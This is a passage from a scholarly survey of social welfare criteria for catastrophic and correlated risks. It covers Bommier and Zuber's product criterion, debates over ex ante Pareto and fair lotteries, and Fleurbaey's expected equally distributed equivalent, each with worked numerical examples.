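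Bommier and colleagues compared two planners. One adds up utilities but discounts them at 1.5% a year for pure time preference, the rate in William Nordhaus's widely used DICE model. The other uses the product and has no pure time preference. They set *ε* so that both planners would choose the same long-run interest rate and capital stock if pollution had no effect on the chance of collapse. The planners also responded almost identically to a sudden 5% rise in productivity. An economist who observed only saving and interest rates therefore could not tell which criterion a society was following.

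Once pollution affects the risk of collapse, the planners choose very different policies.

| | Discounted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Emissions stay close to the path chosen when pollution is harmless, and the added risk is about 0.01% a year by 2150 | Cleaner technology comes in after 15 periods and keeps greenhouse gases below twice the pre-industrial level |
| Higher risk | No cleaner technology in the first years, and the annual risk is about 0.02% by 2100 | About 40% of output goes to cutting emissions at once, which keeps the added risk below 0.001% a year |

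The planner who uses the product responds to the lower risk much as the other planner responds to a risk 100 times greater. The severity of the collapse matters about as much as the choice of criterion. Cutting consumption after the collapse to $10 a year, which Bommier and colleagues associate with human extinction, affects either planner about as much as multiplying the risk by 100.

It would be natural to credit the stricter policy to catastrophe avoidance, but the model's formulas point to a different cause. They give the value of reducing this year's risk of collapse, measured by how much consumption the planner would give up for it. If *μ* is the annual risk, *θ* the rate of pure time preference and *u*′ the utility of a little more consumption, then with constant consumption and risk the value is

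*u*/[*u*′(*μ* + *θ*)] for the discounted sum, and *u*/(*u*′*μ*) for the product.

The second formula doesn't contain *ε* because, with constant consumption and risk, two effects of *ε* cancel exactly. A higher *ε* makes the planner more averse to an early collapse, but it also makes present consumption more valuable, since society may end before it can consume later. A planner who used the plain sum without pure time preference would have the same formula and give up just as much consumption to reduce the risk.

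Suppose the annual risk is 0.1%. The planner who discounts at 1.5% would give up consumption worth about 0.6% of a year's utility to lower this year's risk by one in 10,000. The planner who uses the product would give up 10%, as would one who used the plain sum without pure time preference. The second planner would therefore give up 16 times as much as the first, and 151 times as much if the annual risk were 0.01%. In its summary of a 2014 version, *Models as usual for unusual risks?*, the Paris School of Economics puts the value of lowering the risk at around ten times that in standard models.

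The simulations support this explanation. When Bommier and colleagues lowered pure time preference to 0.1%, the rate Nicholas Stern used in his review of climate economics, and recalibrated *ε* to match, the two planners chose nearly the same paths, mostly because the planner using the discounted sum now cut emissions much more. Adopting the product would therefore give someone who already rejects pure time preference little extra reason to prevent collapse.

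The product matters more for economists who think a planner's discount rate should match market interest rates. They usually take those rates as evidence that people care less about the future, and infer that society should spend little on preventing distant disasters. The published version, *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?* (2015), concludes that a relatively high discount rate can be compatible with large emissions cuts, because the discounting may reflect aversion to catastrophe instead of impatience.

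### Later work

Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, adopt the idea of a social value of catastrophic risk reduction but not the product. They object that earlier models of climate catastrophe did not explicitly address how much population size should count. Their criterion multiplies the average utility of everyone who ever lives by *N*^*β*, where *N* is the total number of people and *β* lies between 0 and 1. The result is total utility when *β* is 1 and average utility when *β* is 0.

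Any value of *β* between these extremes also makes the planner averse to gambles over how long humanity lasts. If *β* is 0.5 and the generations are equally large and well off, 100 generations for certain count as 10, while an even chance of 200 generations or none counts as about 7.1. The planner is averse to such gambles because each additional person adds less to the total, as in Bommier and Zuber's criterion.

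However, the planner's choices now depend on how many generations have already lived. Suppose the options are one more generation for certain or a 60% chance of two more. If nobody has lived before, the options add 1 and 0.85 respectively, so the planner chooses the certain generation. If 100 generations have already lived, they add 0.050 and 0.060, so the planner takes the gamble. The advice therefore depends on when the planner starts counting. Méjean and colleagues start from the first generation in their model.

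They used the criterion to compare climate policies that differ in cost and in the risk of extinction. In their simulations, the best policy depended more on the effect on extinction risk than on the gradual damage from climate change. Giving more weight to population size usually favored the most ambitious policy. Lower inequality aversion usually did too, but sometimes it had the opposite effect.

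Another way to make a planner averse to bad histories is to keep pure time preference and add aversion to risk about the value of the future as a whole. *Optimal Climate Policy for a Pessimistic Social Planner* (2017) does this with a recursive criterion, in which the value of each period depends on the value of the next. If the planner is risk averse enough, the best policy is to cut emissions sharply at once and relax the cuts later, even when the planner gives the future little weight.

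## Equal chances or equal outcomes

Bommier and Zuber weakened ex ante Pareto because of uncertainty about how long humanity will last. Other writers depart from Harsanyi's premises out of concern for fairness among people alive at the same time. They disagree about whether people should have equal chances or equal outcomes, and each answer conflicts with a different premise. If universal death were unfair by either standard, a planner would have a reason to judge it worse than the same expected number of scattered deaths.

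### A coin toss for a prize

Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to an indivisible prize worth 4 units of utility. A planner can give it to Ann outright or toss a fair coin for it. Either way, one of them ends up with 4 and the other with 0. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued against Harsanyi that the toss is better because it gives Bob a "fair shake". Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, describe the same judgement about a single donated kidney and two patients with equal need who have waited equally long.

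Harsanyi's planner obeys expected utility theory, so he can't value a toss above both of its possible results. Since it is equally good for Ann or Bob to have the prize, tossing for it is no better than giving it to either of them. Diamond therefore rejects Harsanyi's second premise, but he can keep ex ante Pareto.

Some reasons for drawing lots are unrelated to Diamond's. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial, whom Epstein and Segal (1992) quote in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, thought the crew should have drawn lots, partly to guard against favouritism. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, separate this reason from the idea that a chance is itself valuable and should be shared equally among people with equal claims. Diamond's argument depends on the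 second idea, because a planner whom everyone knows to be impartial doesn't need a lottery to prevent favouritism.

Epstein and Segal turned Diamond's view into a criterion. They replace expected utility theory's condition on mixing prospects with two others, both of which concern prospects that are equally good. A one-third chance of the first prospect and a two-thirds chance of the second must be as good as the reverse. If some people prefer the first while others prefer the second, an even chance of each must be better than either. Together with ex ante Pareto and a continuity condition, these imply that the planner's value is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. A simple example is the product of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities. Giving Ann the prize is worth 4 × 0 = 0, tossing a fair coin is worth 2 × 2 = 4, and tossing a biased coin that favors Bob two to one is worth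 about 3.6. Like every ex ante criterion, the product is neutral about correlation.

### Describing the outcome more fully

The philosopher John Broome proposed a way to prefer the coin toss without giving up expected utility theory. If Bob loses a fair toss, he has at least had a chance at the prize, whereas if the planner just gives it to Ann, he is also treated unfairly. A full description of the outcomes should include this difference. If the unfairness lowers Bob's utility by one unit, the total is 4 with the toss and 3 without it, so even a utilitarian prefers the toss. Fleurbaey reasons similarly that if fair chances matter, something relevant was missing from the numbers 4 and 0.

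Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but object that it leaves open how to redescribe outcomes and whether anyone can do it without contradiction. One difficulty is that the proof of Harsanyi's theorem requires recombining outcomes freely into new gambles, which is impossible once outcomes include the chances that led to them. For example, "Bob loses after a fair toss" can't be the certain result of any prospect, because if Bob was certain to lose, the toss wasn't fair.

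Another way to justify the toss is to drop expected utility theory for individuals. If a kidney is worth 1 to each of two patients, and half a chance of one is worth 0.6 rather than 0.5, then tossing a coin is worth 1.2 in total and giving the kidney to one patient is worth 1. A planner who adds up these values prefers the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson find that the best-known alternatives to expected utility theory justify this preference only under rather arbitrary assumptions. They favor a theory in which people can value chances for their own sake.

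### Why not toss again?

Suppose the coin lands and Ann wins. The planner is now about to give Ann the prize while Bob has no chance of it, the same situation that seemed to call for a toss. So the planner should apparently toss again after every toss, and nobody would ever get the prize.

Epstein and Segal answer that the planner should remember the first toss and evaluate what is still to be decided together with what would have happened had the coin landed the other way. Seen from the start, tossing again whenever Ann wins gives her a 25% chance of the prize and Bob 75%. Their expected utilities are then 1 and 3, with a product of 3, which is lower than the 4 from accepting the first result. Hayashi (2011) defends the general idea in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, arguing that collective decisions should depend on the past even though rational individuals are supposed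 to look only forward.

The answer works, but it can lead the planner to treat losers harshly. In another of Epstein and Segal's examples, two people need a treatment worth 10, and the planner also has two units of money, worth 2 to someone who gets one unit and 3 to someone who gets both. The planner tosses a coin for the treatment and plans to give each person one unit of money. After the toss, a planner who forgot it would give all the money to the loser, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. A planner who remembers the toss sticks to the plan because the loser could have won, so the loser gets no treatment and only half the money.

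It is also unclear how far back a planner should look when counting people's chances. Harsanyi objected in 1975 that people already get their genes and circumstances by a natural lottery, and asked why an official's lottery should be fairer. Epstein and Segal agree that natural chance can replace a coin toss. If society must send either a green-eyed or a blue-eyed man to war, a rule that picks green eyes is random when viewed from before either man was born. Their theory doesn't specify when to start counting chances, which is a serious gap because a planner who starts before birth could excuse almost any inequality as the result of a fair draw.

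### Equal chances of a worse world

Fleurbaey objects to equalising chances because it can lead a planner to approve a change that is sure to do harm. He imagines a change in climate with two possible outcomes. In one, the extreme latitudes gain and the low latitudes suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. Both outcomes leave well-being distributed much worse than without the change. But if nobody knows which is coming, everyone's expected utility may be as high as before.

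Suppose two regions would each have 2 units of utility without climate change. With it, one would have 4 and the other 0, with each equally likely to be the lucky one. A planner who multiplies expected utilities values both prospects at 2 × 2 = 4 and judges the change harmless. If the lucky region gets 4.2 instead, the product rises to 2.1 × 2.1 = 4.41 and the planner welcomes the change. But if the planner knew which region would suffer, they would value the result at zero.

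This breaches dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if its outcome is better in every state. Fleurbaey supports the principle by imagining an adviser who has the planner's values and knows what will happen. The planner would want to follow this adviser's advice but usually can't guess it. Here, the adviser would recommend preventing the change whichever scenario was coming, so the planner already knows the advice.

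Diamond's preference for the coin toss also violates dominance if outcomes include only who gets the prize. Broome's redescription removes the violation by treating Bob's loss after a fair toss as less bad than his loss without one. This defence is less attractive in the climate case. To call the change harmless, the planner would have to believe that an earlier chance of being in the other region had fully compensated people in the ruined one. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a lost chance can make an outcome less unfair, but note that it adds nothing to the loser's well-being.

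### Unanimity among people who don't know who will lose

A planner who wants equal outcomes and respects dominance must reject Harsanyi's remaining premise, ex ante Pareto. Ann and Bob are both indifferent between the coin toss and a certain 2 units each, so by ex ante Pareto the two options are equally good. Fleurbaey replies that they are indifferent out of ignorance. If they knew the result, the one who gets 4 would prefer the toss, and the one who gets nothing would prefer the certain 2. The planner doesn't know who will get the 4, but an impartial planner doesn't need to, because the toss will produce (4, 0) in one order or the other, and the planner can compare that with (2, 2) now.

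Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve develop the argument with a case in which everyone strictly prefers the gamble. Two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. She can choose one of two medicines to give them both. The first leaves each child with considerably impaired sight (a utility of 0.8). The second leaves one child with perfect sight (1) and the other with severely impaired sight (0.65), with equal chances for each child. The second medicine gives each child an expected utility of 0.825, so Teresa should choose it according to ex ante Pareto.

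But Teresa gives extra weight to the worse off. If she knew that the second medicine would cure Adam, she would choose the first for Bill's sake, and if she knew it would cure Bill, she would choose the first for Adam's. She can therefore work out that she would choose the first medicine if she had full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it would be irrational to choose the second. If she did, she might tell the child who did badly that she had done the best she could for him with what she knew. They find this unconvincing because, if Teresa could have found out who would lose without giving anything up, she would have been obliged to, and she would then have chosen the first medicine.

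This example is based on a real decision about breast cancer screening. In 2009 a US task force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that, for each woman, the expected harm slightly outweighed the expected benefit. Screening would have greatly helped the few women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think officials responsible for fairness in health should not treat a small expected gain for everyone as decisive.

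This argument against unanimity does not apply when people share a fate. Suppose the second medicine either cured both children or left both severely impaired. With full information, Teresa would choose it in the first case and reject it in the second, so she can't work out in advance what she would choose if fully informed. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that their argument then leaves ex ante Pareto unchallenged. A planner averse to catastrophe overrides unanimity in exactly these cases, as when Ann and Bob would both rather share a 40% risk of death than have a coin decide which of them dies. The planner can't object that the shared risk is sure to sacrifice someone, because there is a 60% chance that both survive.

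### Replies in defence of ex ante Pareto

A defender might object that if Adam and Bill were adults who understood the odds and wanted the gamble, Teresa would violate their autonomy by overruling them for their own supposed good. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that autonomy covers the choices people have a right to make, and the decision about the medicine is Teresa's. They also doubt that deferring to poorly informed wishes promotes autonomy. They find the objection stronger when the decision-maker acts as someone's agent. A doctor whose patient has asked her to look after his expected interests shouldn't recommend something that is on balance bad for him, and the task force was to some extent advising women as their agent.

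Another reply is that risk does not always come from ignorance. If the coin's result is truly undetermined, nobody is the loser yet, so there is no hidden fact about who would object. Fleurbaey thinks most practical risks do involve facts that people don't know. He adds that even if the world is undetermined, someone who learns the result has more information than someone who judged beforehand.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* raises a different possibility, that ex ante Pareto is sound but incompletely stated. A person's chances depend on how we describe the person. Bob has a 50% chance of the prize, but "whoever loses the toss" has none. The paper considers two ways of completing the principle, one of which makes it equivalent to a version of utilitarianism. On the more promising reading, the principle applies only if a prospect is better for everyone no matter how we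 describe them. It would then give Teresa no reason to choose the gamble, but would still apply when everyone is sure to share the same fate.

Utilitarians can reject the assumption about the worse off. The second medicine gives a total of 1.65 and the first 1.6, so a utilitarian in Teresa's place would choose the second even after learning which child would lose. Full information and ex ante Pareto conflict only for someone who would choose the smaller total under certainty. Someone surer of ex ante Pareto than of that choice can reject the choice and conclude that the second medicine is better.

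The hardest reply for egalitarians comes from a much weaker principle that Fleurbaey himself examines. Suppose only some people face a risk, they all face the same one, and everyone else's well-being is certain and unaffected. If the risk improves the expected utility of those who take it, it seems odd to forbid it. Nobody in the group is sure to lose, so the argument from ignorance doesn't apply. Now compare three prospects:

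| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 2 |
| Ann gambles | 4.01 or 0.01 | 2 |
| Both gamble together | 2.99 or 0.99 | 2.99 or 0.99 |

Ann's gamble raises her expected utility to 2.01 and doesn't affect Bob, so it is better than safety. The joint gamble lowers both expected utilities to 1.99, so it is worse than safety, and therefore worse than Ann's gamble. But if the coin lands heads, Ann and Bob get (4.01, 2) from Ann's gamble and (2.99, 2.99) from the joint one. If it lands tails, they get (0.01, 2) and (0.99, 0.99). In each case the two gambles' totals are nearly the same, so an egalitarian prefers the joint gamble's more equal result. By dominance, the joint gamble then can't be worse than Ann's.

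The planner must give up either dominance, the preference for equality, or Ann's freedom to take a good risk alone. Fleurbaey proves that anyone who keeps dominance and the weak principle must use a weighted sum of expected utilities. He has to reject the weak principle, and he admits this is harder to justify than rejecting ex ante Pareto in full.

### Attempts to keep both concerns

Many people find both the coin toss and the certain 2 units each attractive. They would rather divide a prize, but would toss a coin for it if it couldn't be divided. In the literature on public safety, *Measuring Equity in Public Risk* defines separate measures for the equality of people's risks and the equality of the resulting deaths, and combines both with the number of deaths. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* does the same within expected utility theory by treating equality of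 risk as a feature of the process that leads to the deaths. This partly resembles Broome's proposal, because the planner's evaluation includes how people came to die.

Fishburn and Straffin (1989), in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation*, start instead by comparing whole distributions of possible deaths. As Fishburn had done for two people, they look for the largest compatible sets of axioms. Their approach doesn't require the planner to choose weights, as scoring each concern separately does, but it makes the trade-offs less explicit, and some of the axioms may turn out to be incompatible.

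The conflict is milder when the only outcomes are life and death. Bovens and Fleurbaey show that planners then have more ways to satisfy ex ante and ex post aims together, partly because there is no middling outcome that everyone could receive for certain. Independent risks also ease the conflict. As in Keeney's proof, a planner who scores the loss of both Ann and Bob at 1.5 then prefers equal risks. This planner obeys expected utility theory and never overrides a unanimous preference, because lowering both people's independent risks always improves the score. This no longer holds once correlation can vary, because the same two risks can then produce different scores.

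A more direct approach averages an ex ante criterion and an ex post one. In this example, the ex ante value is the expected utility of whoever has the worst chances, and the ex post value is the average utility of whoever ends up worst off.

| | Ex ante value | Ex post value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the prize | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss for the prize | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 units each for certain | 2 | 2 | 2 |

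Many people want exactly this ranking, but Fleurbaey objects that such mixtures combine the drawbacks of both criteria. They violate dominance, because the toss scores higher than giving Ann and Bob 0.9 each for certain, even though either result of the toss would score lower if it were certain. They can also override what everyone prefers. If the prize is worth 4.2, Ann and Bob both prefer the toss to getting 2 each for certain, but the planner scores the toss at only 1.05 and overrules them.

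More recent work puts the mixture inside each person's utility. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, argue that a planner should equalise a combination of each person's final and expected well-being. They have in mind choices that affect who will exist, but the idea also works for Ann and Bob. If the planner gives the two components equal weight, the winner of the toss counts as having 3 and the loser 1. Giving Ann the prize outright leaves them at 4 and 0, and the certain division leaves both at 2. An egalitarian then ranks the three as before in every state, without violating dominance. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, also aim to bring fair chances into an ex post criterion. The planner still has to decide how much an unrealised chance is worth, and overrides some unanimous preferences.

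### Equality when everyone dies

Bovens compares several concerns a planner might have, using three people and three equally likely states. In the shared pattern, all three people die in one state and nobody dies in the others. In the fixed pattern, a different person dies in each state. In the third pattern, the same person dies in every state. All three patterns have an expected toll of one death. To score a pattern on a concern, he averages the square roots of the relevant numbers and squares the result. This lowers the score when the numbers are unequal. For example, 1, 1 and 0 average 0.67 but score 0.44. The table gives the scores, where higher is better.

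| The planner's concern | Shared | Fixed | One known victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal chances | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Unequal outcomes | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Risk to each individual | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Catastrophe | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Only a concern about catastrophe makes the shared pattern worse than the fixed one. A planner who wants equal chances is indifferent between them, and one who wants equal outcomes prefers the shared pattern, in which all three die or none do. Bovens lets planners combine concerns by weighting them or by using one to break ties left by another. But combining the two kinds of equality cannot make the shared pattern worse, since neither does so on its own.

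Broome's theory of fairness has the same implication. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes a passage according to which people with equal claims to a good are treated with perfect fairness if they all get the same amount, even if that is nothing. The duty to satisfy people's claims must therefore rest on something other than fairness. If everyone has an equal claim to go on living, an event that kills them all creates no unfairness between them. It leaves every claim unmet, but a planner who adds up unmet claims is in effect counting expected deaths, and so is neutral about whether people's risks of death are correlated.

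Equality can even count against keeping some people alive. The refuge for 100 of a society's 1,000 members raised the chance of disaster to 1.11%, but with places drawn by lot, each person's risk stayed at 1%. Chances are equal with or without the refuge, but outcomes are less equal with it because only those with places survive a disaster. The planner who averages the two criteria scores the society at 0.990 without the refuge and 0.989 with it, so would not build it.

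## Fleurbaey's criterion of the expected equally distributed equivalent

In the criterion that Fleurbaey published in 2010, a planner who prefers equal outcomes decides how much worse an outcome is for being unequal by finding the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it. This level is the equally distributed equivalent, an idea that Serge-Christophe Kolm and Anthony Atkinson developed around 1970 for measuring economic inequality. The planner finds the equivalent for each state of the world and then takes the expected value.

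### Calculating the equivalent

A standard formula for the equivalent is

φ⁻¹[(φ(*u*₁) + φ(*u*₂) + … + φ(*u*ₙ))/*n*],

where φ is again a curve that flattens as it rises, and φ⁻¹ reverses it. If φ is the square root, the planner averages the square roots of people's utilities and squares the result. When Ann lives and Bob dies, the roots are 1 and 0, their average is 0.5, and the equivalent is 0.25. When both live or both die, the equivalent is simply 1 or 0.

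| Pattern | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Independent | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Shared | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

This reverses a catastrophe-averse planner's ranking. The first death lowers the value by 0.75 and the second by 0.25, so losing both people is only a third worse than losing one.

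The last step, reversing the curve, makes the planner sensitive to correlation. A planner who only added up the square roots gave all three patterns the same score. That planner also preferred a certain 1.5 units each to a coin toss that would give Ann and Bob either 4 units each or nothing, although they both wanted the toss. Fleurbaey finds this hard to justify, since the toss can't create any inequality. His planner values the toss at 2 units and accepts it. If the toss instead gives 4 units to one of them and nothing to the other, the equally distributed equivalent is 1 unit whichever way the coin lands, so his planner chooses the certain 1.5.

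In Keeney's conflict, this planner favors equal risks. The expected value is 0.85 if Ann alone faces a 20% risk of death and 0.855 if she and Bob face independent risks of 10% each.

With more people, the equivalent under the square root is the square of the fraction who survive. If 1,000 people each face an independent 1% risk of death, its expected value is 0.9801. The planner would rather expose them to a single event that kills everyone, as long as its probability is below 1.99%, which is almost twice the risk each person faced independently.

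### Three axioms

Fleurbaey derives the criterion from three requirements:

1. Dominance: a prospect whose outcome is better in every state is better.
2. Pareto for equal risk: if everyone ends up equally well off in every state of both prospects, the one that gives everyone higher expected utility is better.
3. Pareto for no risk: if two prospects involve no uncertainty, the one that gives everyone higher utility is better.

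By Pareto for no risk, any unequal outcome is better than an equal one in which everyone is worse off than its worst-off member, and worse than an equal one in which everyone is better off than its best-off member. The planner's ranking switches at a single level of well-being in between. If the ranking has no jumps, the equal outcome at that level is as good as the unequal one, so that level is the equally distributed equivalent.

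The next step replaces the outcome in every state with its equally distributed equivalent. By dominance, the new prospect is as good as the old one. Within each state, everyone now has the same utility, so Pareto for equal risk applies, and the planner must rank prospects by the expected utility that everyone shares, which is the expected value of the equivalents. Unlike Harsanyi, Fleurbaey doesn't assume that the planner obeys expected utility theory. The planner takes expected values because individuals do, and Pareto for equal risk requires the planner to follow their preferences when they all have the same utility in each state.

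The axioms don't determine the equivalent of an unequal outcome. If it is the average utility, the planner is a utilitarian and is neutral about correlation. If φ is the square instead of the square root, one survivor out of two is worth 0.71, and the fixed, independent and shared patterns score 0.71, 0.60 and 0.50, the same scores given by the catastrophe-averse planner who took the square root of the fraction of people who survive. The axioms therefore permit catastrophe avoidance. But the shared pattern always scores 0.5, so a planner who ranks it below the fixed pattern must think it better for one person to have 1 and the other 0 than for both to have 0.5. A planner who is averse to inequality can't accept that, though someone who dreads catastrophes might, on the ground that it matters whether anyone survives and not how large the gap is between the two people.

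They might instead reject Pareto for equal risk. If utility is proportional to the years people have left, this axiom requires the planner to prefer a 50% chance that everyone dies immediately to the certainty that everyone loses slightly more than half of their remaining years. Fleurbaey attributes resistance to this preference to worry about later generations.

### A hazard that threatens two people

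Fleurbaey applies the criterion to a hazard that may strike a society. If it strikes, only two people risk death, each with a 50% chance, and everyone else lives to the same age. He compares the value of making the hazard less likely in three cases: exactly one of the two would die, their risks are independent, or they would live or die together. For any φ that flattens as it rises, prevention is worth most in the first case and least in the last.

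He finds it especially intuitive that a hazard sure to kill someone should be less acceptable than one with a good chance of killing nobody. He concedes that it is less intuitive to prefer a hazard that kills both people or neither to independent risks, but points out that such a hazard has the best chance of killing nobody.

That reason only partly matches the criterion. Suppose three people each face an independent 50% risk of death, so the chance that nobody dies is 12.5%. Under a second hazard, there is a 25% chance that nobody dies and a 75% chance that exactly two of them die, chosen by lottery. Each person's risk is still 50%, and the chance that nobody dies has doubled, but the planner who uses the square root values both prospects at 0.33. The planner ranks these prospects by the chance that nobody dies only at the extreme of inequality aversion, where the equivalent is the utility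 of the worst-off person.

How much correlation matters also depends on the size of the society. If the two people are the whole society, preventing the three hazards is worth 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5. If they belong to a society of 1,000, preventing the first is worth only 0.05% more than preventing the last. A planner with this φ is therefore almost neutral about correlation in ordinary accidents, and strongly prefers a shared fate only when a danger threatens a large part of the population.

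### Risks that leave the ranking of people unchanged

The version with φ follows individual preferences about risk only when everyone ends up equal. Suppose Ann has 9 units whatever happens, and Bob can have either 1.9 for certain or an even chance of 4 or 0. Bob prefers the gamble, and Ann will be better off than him whatever the outcome. But if φ is the square root, the planner values the certain prospect at 4.79 and the gamble at 4.25, and so chooses the certain prospect against Bob's preference.

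Fleurbaey avoids this with a family of criteria that he calls generalized Gini. In each state, the planner ranks people from worst off to best off and takes a weighted average of their utilities, with larger weights for lower ranks. The weights are the same in every state, so the planner evaluates a risk that leaves everyone's rank unchanged by taking the weighted average of their expected utilities. With weights of two-thirds and one-third, Bob's gamble is worth 4.33 and the certain prospect 4.27, so the planner lets him take it. Fleurbaey proves that these are the only continuous criteria that treat people alike, satisfy dominance and respect individual expected utility whenever ranks don't change.

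The family allows any degree of inequality aversion. It ranges from utilitarianism, with equal weights, to absolute priority for the lowest rank, where the planner looks at the next rank only to break ties.

However, ranks usually do change when people's lives are at stake. With the same weights, the fixed, independent and shared patterns score 0.33, 0.42 and 0.50, so their order is unchanged. The planner still prefers a shared 50% risk to a 20% chance that nobody dies and an 80% chance that exactly one person does. The latter arrangement scores 0.47, even though each person's risk is only 40%.

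### The welfare of people who face no risk

Under all these criteria except the utilitarian one, a planner can't judge a risk by looking only at the people who take it. Suppose Ann can have 2 units for certain or an even chance of 4.5 or 0, and Bob is unaffected either way. If Bob has 5 units, the planner with weights of two-thirds and one-third values Ann's gamble at 3.17 and her safe option at 3, so she may gamble. If Bob has 2, the planner values the gamble at 1.75 and the safe option at 2, and objects to the gamble. In this second case, Ann would fall below Bob if she lost and rise above him if she won, and the planner gives less weight to the gain than to the loss.

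Fleurbaey finds this much harder to defend than the criterion's sensitivity to correlation. When Ann and Bob gamble on opposite sides of a coin, the planner can see by looking at both of them that one is sure to lose. But the planner learns almost nothing about how Ann's gamble will end from looking at Bob if he faces no risk.

In real life, only the dead face no risk at all. If the planner counts them too, the shared risk that the living should accept depends on how well people lived centuries ago. Suppose the 1,000 people above had 9,000 predecessors. If the predecessors' lives were all worth 0, the planner who uses the square root would still accept a shared risk of up to 1.99% in place of independent risks of 1%. If their lives were as good as those of today's survivors, the limit would be 1.05%.

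The planner could disregard the dead, but the verdict would then depend on when the planner makes it, because people would stop being counted when they die. Fleurbaey regards this as a deep failure of rationality.

He also proves that the problem has no easy technical solution. A planner who respects dominance and is averse to inequality can't always approve a risk that a group shares equally, even if it is better for everyone in the group and affects nobody else, as the two rival gambles in the previous section showed. To prove this generally for two people, let *e*(*a*, *b*) be the equivalent when Ann has utility *a* and Bob has utility *b*. If the planner must respect the expected utility of anyone who takes a risk alone, *e* can contain only a constant, multiples of *a* and *b*, and a multiple of *ab*, for the same reason as in Bommier and Zuber's derivation. But if both have utility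 *x*, the equivalent is *x* by definition. This rules out the constant and the *ab* term, so *e* is a weighted average of *a* and *b*, and the planner must judge risks by a weighted sum of expected utilities.

Bommier and Zuber can keep the *ab* term because they don't require the planner to respect people's preferences about risks they all share. Fleurbaey's planner respects those preferences but can overrule someone who takes a risk alone. A planner who wants to respect both kinds of preference has to give up aversion to inequality, and with it any concern for whether people's risks are correlated.

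### Fleurbaey's replies

Fleurbaey offers four considerations that he thinks make the problem less serious. One is that it isn't strange to care about inequality between the living and the dead. Under the generalized Gini criteria, a generation that is sure to live better than its ancestors can take any common risk that raises its expected utility. Like advocates of sustainability, the planner objects only when bad luck might leave people worse off than their ancestors. This answer is reasonable for risks to prosperity, but it helps less with risks of death, because people who die young in a disaster may well be worse off than ancestors who lived full lives.

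He also argues that people who face no risk provide some information. If the planner cares only about the worst-off person and Bob has 2 units, Ann's gamble can't raise the lowest utility above 2 but might push it lower. That is true, but it counts against the gamble only if one already thinks Ann's position relative to Bob matters more than her own prospects, which is the point in dispute.

Fleurbaey expects few serious inconsistencies if the planner leaves out the dead. They would arise only from detailed plans about choices that affect future generations alone, and most decisions also affect people living now. He thinks the consequences are unlikely to be shocking whether or not the planner counts the dead. The example of the 9,000 predecessors suggests otherwise for large common dangers, because leaving out those predecessors can nearly double the shared risk the planner accepts in a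 decision that affects everyone alive.

Finally, he distinguishes evaluating prospects from choosing policies. The inequality that risk-taking creates may be regrettable, but preventing people from taking risks could make them miserable, and the planner may then prefer to let them. This will often be true in practice, but the distinction doesn't help when Ann can keep her 2 units without burdening anyone. The planner then still objects to a gamble that she wants and that harms nobody else.

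### How much separability a planner can keep

In *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, Fleurbaey and Zuber require only that the ranking not depend on the utility level of people who face no risk and whom the choice doesn't affect. They don't extend this to people who face risks of their own, because the planner could then no longer take correlation into account.

Apart from the utilitarian average, only multiplicative criteria survive. When utilities start at zero, an inequality-averse planner has to calculate the equivalent as

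(1/*ε*)[(1 + *εu*₁)^(1/*n*) × … × (1 + *εu*ₙ)^(1/*n*) − 1],

where *ε* is positive. If *ε* is 8, one survivor out of two is worth (√9 × √1 − 1)/8 = 0.25, so this planner gives Ann and Bob's three patterns the same scores as the one who uses the square root. The difference is that Bob's utility, if it is certain, now multiplies the value of both of Ann's options by the same factor and can't change which is better.

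However, the number of such people still matters, so the planner still has to count the dead, despite no longer needing to know how well they lived. Suppose Ann can either have 1 unit for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of a prize or nothing. Going by her own expected utility, she would gamble for any prize above 2. If she and Bob are the whole population, the planner approves only if the prize is above 3. As the population grows, whether the added people are living or dead, the required prize rises towards 10.

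The planner's aversion to inequality is also limited. If utility can take any positive value, the most inequality-averse criterion of this kind uses the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* people's utilities. The geometric mean doesn't work if death has a utility of zero, because a single death would then be as bad as the loss of everyone. On the scale economists commonly use, the geometric mean has an inequality aversion of 1. An aversion above 2 requires a utility scale on which nobody is ever more than twice as well off as anyone else, and an aversion above 3 lowers that maximum ratio to one and a half.

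Changing the exponents from 1/*n* to 1/*q* removes the influence of the number of dead people, but the planner then respects expected utility only when exactly *q* people share a risk. Setting *q* to 1 gives the version of Bommier and Zuber's criterion that favors risk equity. Aversion to inequality rules out their catastrophe-avoiding version. For any *q*, these inequality-averse planners judge losing both Ann and Bob to be less than twice as bad as losing one, so they all prefer the shared pattern.

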